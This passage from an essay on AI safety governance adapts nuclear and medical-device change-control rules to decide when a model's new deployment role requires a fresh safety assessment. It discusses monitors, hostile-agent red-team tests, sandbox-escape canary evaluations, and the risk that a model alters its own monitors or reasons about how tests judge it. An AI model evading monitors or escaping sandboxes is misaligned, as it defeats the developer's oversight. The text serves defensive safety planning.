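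The word "minimal" is the weak point of this test. NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to replace an older test, the "unreviewed safety question", with one that allowed minimal increases. For the consequences of an accident, the staff treated an increase as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory limit. The staff and the industry both accepted the 10% figure, but advisers to the NRC objected that nobody had properly justified it. The advisers also wanted to know how plant owners would manage incremental changes.

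They had reason to ask, because the report that serves as the baseline includes the changes an owner has already made under the rule. Take a limit of 25 units and a calculated radiation dose of 5. The first change may add 2 units, a tenth of the gap of 20. The next may add 1.8, and so on. After seven changes that each use the full allowance, the dose is

$$25 - 20 \times 0.9^{7} \approx 15.4$$

The dose has tripled even though no single change exceeded the 10% allowance. A separate guideline value for each type of accident can stop the increase earlier. Still, an AI developer that uses the eight questions should not use the same baseline.

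### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a moderate-risk medical device usually gets it onto the market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Under 21 CFR 807.81, the maker must submit again for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. A change in intended use can require a new submission even if the device has not changed.

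Some software reads brain scans and moves suspected strokes to the top of a radiologist's queue. If the maker starts selling it to diagnose strokes without a radiologist, the code may be the same, but a missed stroke would leave the patient untreated rather than waiting longer. The evidence that supported the first use, such as how much sooner radiologists saw urgent scans, wouldn't support the second.

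FDA guidance from 2017 handles a series of small changes better than the nuclear rule does. A manufacturer compares the changed device with the version in its most recently cleared submission, not with the version just before the latest change, and assesses multiple changes both individually and together.

A 2022 law also lets the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the effect on risk. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. The stroke software's plan might allow retraining on images from another brand of scanner if accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't fall. FDA guidance requires changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use, so the plan couldn't cover the move to unsupervised diagnosis. The tests in a plan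 are meant to show that a device still does its existing job, and they aren't chosen to find the risks of a new one.

Heron's developer could write a similar plan in March. It might allow coding runs to grow from 30 minutes to two hours if the model still solves fewer than 8 of the 20 intrusion tasks at the new length. Product teams would then get a quick answer to this common request. The plan would not cover write access to training code, whatever the model's score.

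This method's weakness is its reliance on intended use. A stroke detector has a narrow purpose, but a developer can describe Heron's as "professional assistance" and claim that it covers almost anything. The developer could do the same under the EU's AI Act. Under FDA rules, a device's intended use also doesn't change just because the company knows doctors use it for something new. A similar exception for AI would excuse a developer that knew customers were switching off approvals and did nothing.

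### Recording assumptions and watching them

A safety case has to specify the conditions under which its argument is valid, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). A *dynamic safety case* also connects those conditions to live data. Cârlan and colleagues proposed such a system for advanced AI in December 2024, borrowing from work on self-driving cars, and tried it on a template argument about cyberattack capability.

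The developer first breaks the argument into claims and writes down what each one assumes. Next, the developer gives each assumption a measurable *safety performance indicator* with a limit. If an indicator crosses its limit, the system marks the claim that relies on that assumption as unsupported and traces which larger claims depended on it. People then repair the argument, restrict the model or stop it. For example, one of Heron's claims might be that experts catch bad research code. This claim assumes at least eight hours of expert time per project, and the indicator is the number of those hours in the staff's time records.

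In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) derived indicators for a self-taxiing aircraft from the risk assessment behind its safety case, so that measurements in operation could revise the estimated risk. *ACCESS* (2024) covers how to trace a changed engineering document to the parts of the safety argument that rely on it. For an AI product, those documents would include the system prompt and the list of permissions.

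Developers have to choose how strongly to react to a bad test result. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) contrasts a rule that refutes a claim at once with an approach that updates a probability. Suppose a safety assessment assumes that a monitor misses at most 3% of harmful actions. The monitor missed one of the 100 harmful actions that testers originally planted, but four of the latest 100. An immediate rule rejects the claim because 4% is over the limit. Pooling the two sets gives five misses in 200, or 2.5%, so the claim is kept. Pooling avoids false alarms when nothing has changed. After a change of role, though, the first 100 come from a different job, so developers shouldn't pool them with the new results.

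When a change is deliberate, waiting for an indicator to show that an assumption has failed is too slow. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), on automated vehicles, argues that a system in service should never have an invalid safety argument. When staff ask for terminal access, they already know which assumption will fail, so the developer can revise the safety argument first. Indicators are more useful for gradual, unplanned changes, such as customers approving fewer actions over time.

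Current AI safety cases are often not maintained throughout a system's life. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize the AI literature for concentrating on whether a finished system is safe to deploy, while older industries maintain a safety case from early design until the system is retired. A case written for a single launch decision may describe the system well at launch but include no criteria for when to reopen the case.

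### The safeguard claims that each role removes

A developer can start building such an argument from the safeguard claims in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the same claims used earlier to check the overnight product. OpenAI's approach requires at least one claim that adequately addresses each plausible route to severe harm. A new role therefore weakens the argument most where a route depended on a single claim, and the developer needs a map from routes to claims to find those routes.

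The table starts from Heron as a chat assistant and shows what happens to each claim in the other roles. "Retest" means the claim could still be true, but the chat evidence doesn't establish it.

| Claim | Agent in a consumer product | Unattended coding agent | Internal research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness: users can't get harmful help | Retest with tools | Retest with tools | Retest, or gone if staff use a version that doesn't refuse |
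| Usage monitoring catches misuse in time | Retest on actions | Retest on commands | Retest on commands and cluster jobs |
| Trust-based access | Unchanged | Unchanged, if the customers are the same | Stronger, since only staff have access |
| Lack of autonomous capability | Retest | Gone in its broad form | Gone in its broad form |
| Value alignment in new settings | Retest | Retest | Retest |
| Instruction alignment | Retest | Retest over long runs | Retest over long runs |
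| Reliable oversight of actions | Weaker, if the user approves only payments | Human approval gone during the run | Gone if the model can alter its monitors, otherwise retest |
| System architecture limits what it can do | Gone for the user's accounts | Gone for the repository | Gone for research code and the cluster |

A developer that sells Heron to work overnight can't claim that the model is unable to carry out tasks autonomously. It could still make a narrower claim, based on the test OpenAI suggests, that Heron can't complete the particular harmful sequence in the threat model without human direction. Heron might refactor code for eight hours and still be unable to carry out a major cyberattack. The developer would need new evidence for the narrower claim, from tests that last as long as the new runs.

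AISI also accepts safety arguments based on capability tests for loss of control, as long as models lack the abilities needed to cause it. For more capable models, the argument depends more on oversight and architecture, which a change of role alters most directly.

### An illustrative screening test

The test below combines the three methods as an illustration, and no company or regulator uses it in this form. Its event, baseline and consequences follow the parts of a trigger set out at the start. As before, a safety officer from outside the team answers in writing, and "we don't know" counts as a yes.

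| Question | Counts as a yes, compared with the last full assessment | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The model can change, send or start something new, directly or through another system | Recheck the architecture claim. Full assessment if it can reach training code, monitors or model weights |
| Run length | The longest run is more than double the longest one tested | Repeat the autonomy and instruction tests at the new length |
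| Oversight | A person no longer approves something the assessment assumed, or has less time to do it | Test the monitors and reviewers that remain |
| Volume | Unapproved decisions per day have more than tripled, or have risen from zero | Recalculate expected failures and reviewers' workload |
| Worst outcome | The role could cause a serious harm that the assessment didn't analyse, or make a known one irreversible | Full assessment before the change |

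The factors of two and three are no better justified than the NRC's 10%. A developer could start with them and adjust them after seeing which flagged changes mattered.

For volume, the officer needs a number that rises whichever way a role expands. One candidate is the number of consequential decisions a day that nobody approves first:

$$U = N \times d \times (1-a)$$

Here *N* is the number of runs a day, *d* is the number of consequential decisions in each run, and *a* is the share of those decisions that a person approves beforehand. The next table shows a small coding helper going through three modest changes.

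| Month | Change | Unapproved decisions a day | Growth since last step | Growth since full assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 runs, 50 decisions each, 80% approved | 1,000 | – | – |
| April | 180 runs | 1,800 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| June | 90 decisions per run | 3,240 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| August | 64% approved | 5,832 | 1.8 times | 5.8 times |

No change comes near tripling the number from the step before, but the June change crosses that threshold when compared with March, even though run length and the number of runs have each less than doubled. Comparing with March uses a *cumulative baseline*, meaning that each change is added to all the others since the last full assessment. Passing the screen doesn't reset the baseline. A partial test resets it only for what was tested, so a good result at two hours moves the baseline for run length but not for volume.

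### Screening the research agent

Heron's research team wants write access to the company's research code, permission to start jobs on the training cluster, and runs of up to eight hours. The team expects 40 runs a day, each with 500 consequential decisions. Colleagues would approve the 5% of those decisions that are merges into the main codebase.

All five answers are yes. Heron gains new permissions, including access to training code. Eight hours is 16 times the half-hour limit in the March intrusion test. Unapproved decisions rise from zero to 19,000 a day, because in chat a person read every output before anything happened. The March assessment also didn't consider a damaged training run whose effects pass to the next model. The developer must therefore carry out a full assessment, but need not repeat every test.

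A rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 lets companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors in commercial applications. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that companies must identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, such as design, site or hazards. Applying the same approach to Heron gives this list.

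| Evidence from March | Status in the research role | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons knowledge, tested at full strength without refusals | Survives, if the testers used comparable tools | None for now |
| Network intrusion: 4 of 20 tasks in half an hour | A lower bound | The same tasks over eight hours, with the research tools |
| Refusals in conversation | Survive for chat only | The same requests, written as research tasks |
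| 3,000 clean chat trials | Give no failure rate for this role | 300 full-length runs in varied copies of the codebase |
| A monitor that reads messages | Doesn't cover commands or jobs | Staff play a hostile agent and count what the monitor misses |
| No terminal or stored passwords | False | Attempts to escape from weakened copies of the sandbox |

OpenAI suggests versions of the last two tests. For oversight, testers can act as a hostile agent, or train a model to be one, and check that the monitor catches most of the harmful behaviour. For security, OpenAI's "canary evaluations" test whether a model can get past simpler, weaker versions of the controls. The developer has some safety margin only if Heron fails to get past these weaker versions, though the real controls may still hold if it succeeds.

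The full-length runs should include temptations, such as a failing test or a colleague's password in a log file. Some should give the model a restriction in the first hour and a reason to break it in the seventh, because OpenAI's long-horizon model got worse at remembering instructions as runs went on. By the earlier failure-rate calculation, 300 independent runs without a failure would support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate per run. At 40 runs a day, that rate could still mean a failure roughly every two and a half days. The developer would need to know how bad those failures could be before accepting that rate.

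The machine time is manageable, since 300 runs of eight hours each, 50 at a time, take 48 hours. If a person spends an hour checking each run, the review takes 300 hours, or nearly a month for two people.

The team might prefer to give Heron a smaller role sooner. Heron could work in half-hour runs, reading the research code and proposing edits, while a person applies each edit and approves each cluster job. This keeps unapproved decisions close to zero and preserves most of the oversight claim, although reading the code could still expose passwords. The team could then request a larger role in stages. Those later requests wouldn't trigger OpenAI's staged reviews, since Heron would already be in internal use, but under the cumulative baseline each one would be compared with March.

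### Cost, false alarms and evasion

Any screen will flag some changes that turn out not to matter. Suppose a developer handles 200 role changes a year, and 10 of them prove important. A sensitive screen catches 9 of the 10 but also flags a fifth of the harmless changes, so staff must make 47 checks. A stricter standard for flagging catches 7 and requires about 17 checks. If each check takes two days, the sensitive screen takes roughly 60 more staff days a year and catches two more important changes. The extra time is well spent if one of those changes would have let a model edit its own monitor, but not if the worst result of either would have been a garbled spreadsheet.

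A rule that protects too much detail can require permission for changes that may not matter to safety. During construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, some changes needed permission only because applicants had put more detail than necessary into the most protected part of the design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now says some of those requests "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. An AI developer would make the same mistake if its safety assessment listed every tool by version number, because each software update would then look like a change of role.

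Staff can also evade a fixed rule without breaking it. A team that can't get an eight-hour limit approved might schedule eight one-hour runs, each reading the previous run's notes, so the screen should count a chain of runs with shared memory as one run. Another team might get broad permissions approved in March but not use them until September, so the baseline should record what the testers had the model do rather than everything it had permission to do.

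Reviewers who use their judgement are more likely to catch such tricks than fixed rules are, but they are also more likely to give in to pressure to meet a launch date. Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, because the method depends on arguments that fit their context. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. A screening form can become the same kind of exercise if the officer learns that quickly answering no to all five questions pleases everyone.

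It is probably best to divide the screening questions between software and people. Software can use permission records and run logs to answer the questions about permissions, run length and volume. A person will always need to judge whether the remaining oversight is good enough and what the worst outcome would be. If the reasons for every "no" answer are written down, as in nuclear practice, an auditor can check them later. A plan agreed in advance can save the reviewer from having to assess the most routine requests.

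### Where the comparison with reactors fails

The first four nuclear questions concern accidents that the plant's owner has already analysed. AI developers have no agreed list of accidents. They can ask whether the deletion of a database has become more likely, but two companies could answer honestly from quite different lists. The question about new types of accident is easier to apply to AI, though an honest officer would rarely answer no for a general-purpose agent with broad permissions.

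AI also lacks calculated risk figures of the kind nuclear plants use. In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting plant owners use such figures to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions only minimally. The main figures would be how often the reactor core is likely to be damaged and how often a large early release of radioactive material is likely to follow. The owner would need a risk model that fully covers the change and that the NRC has already accepted in an earlier application. The owner would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of defence.

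Public comments on the proposed rule were due by 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine reports that the NRC's chairman hoped in July that the commission would review a final rule around the end of the year or early in 2027. Even in an industry with decades of operating data, regulators have been slow to let calculated risk decide these cases. The NRC acknowledges that new reactor designs often lack extensive experimental data when their developers first apply for a licence, and a model in a new role is more like one of those designs than like an old plant with a new pump.

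Live monitoring doesn't fill the gap by itself. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors typically report whether a system has broken a constraint, not how likely it is to fail. It can also be unclear which conditions a system is in. With a car, the question might be whether it counts as raining, and with Heron, whether a job that "cleans data" is routine work or a change to the filter that keeps dangerous material out of the next model.

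Some models also reason about how a test will judge them, whereas a pump behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. A plant owner usually knows who operates the plant, but a customer can turn off Heron's approvals at home without telling anyone.

AI developers have an easier job in one respect, because they can test safeguards by repeating failures. Heron's developer can run 300 eight-hour trials in two days and throw away the damaged copies, whereas nobody can put a real reactor through 300 accidents. But those trials give a usable failure rate only for harms that show up within eight hours. A subtle error in a training filter might not show up until the next model is finished, and by then the developer would have recorded the trial that caused it as harmless.
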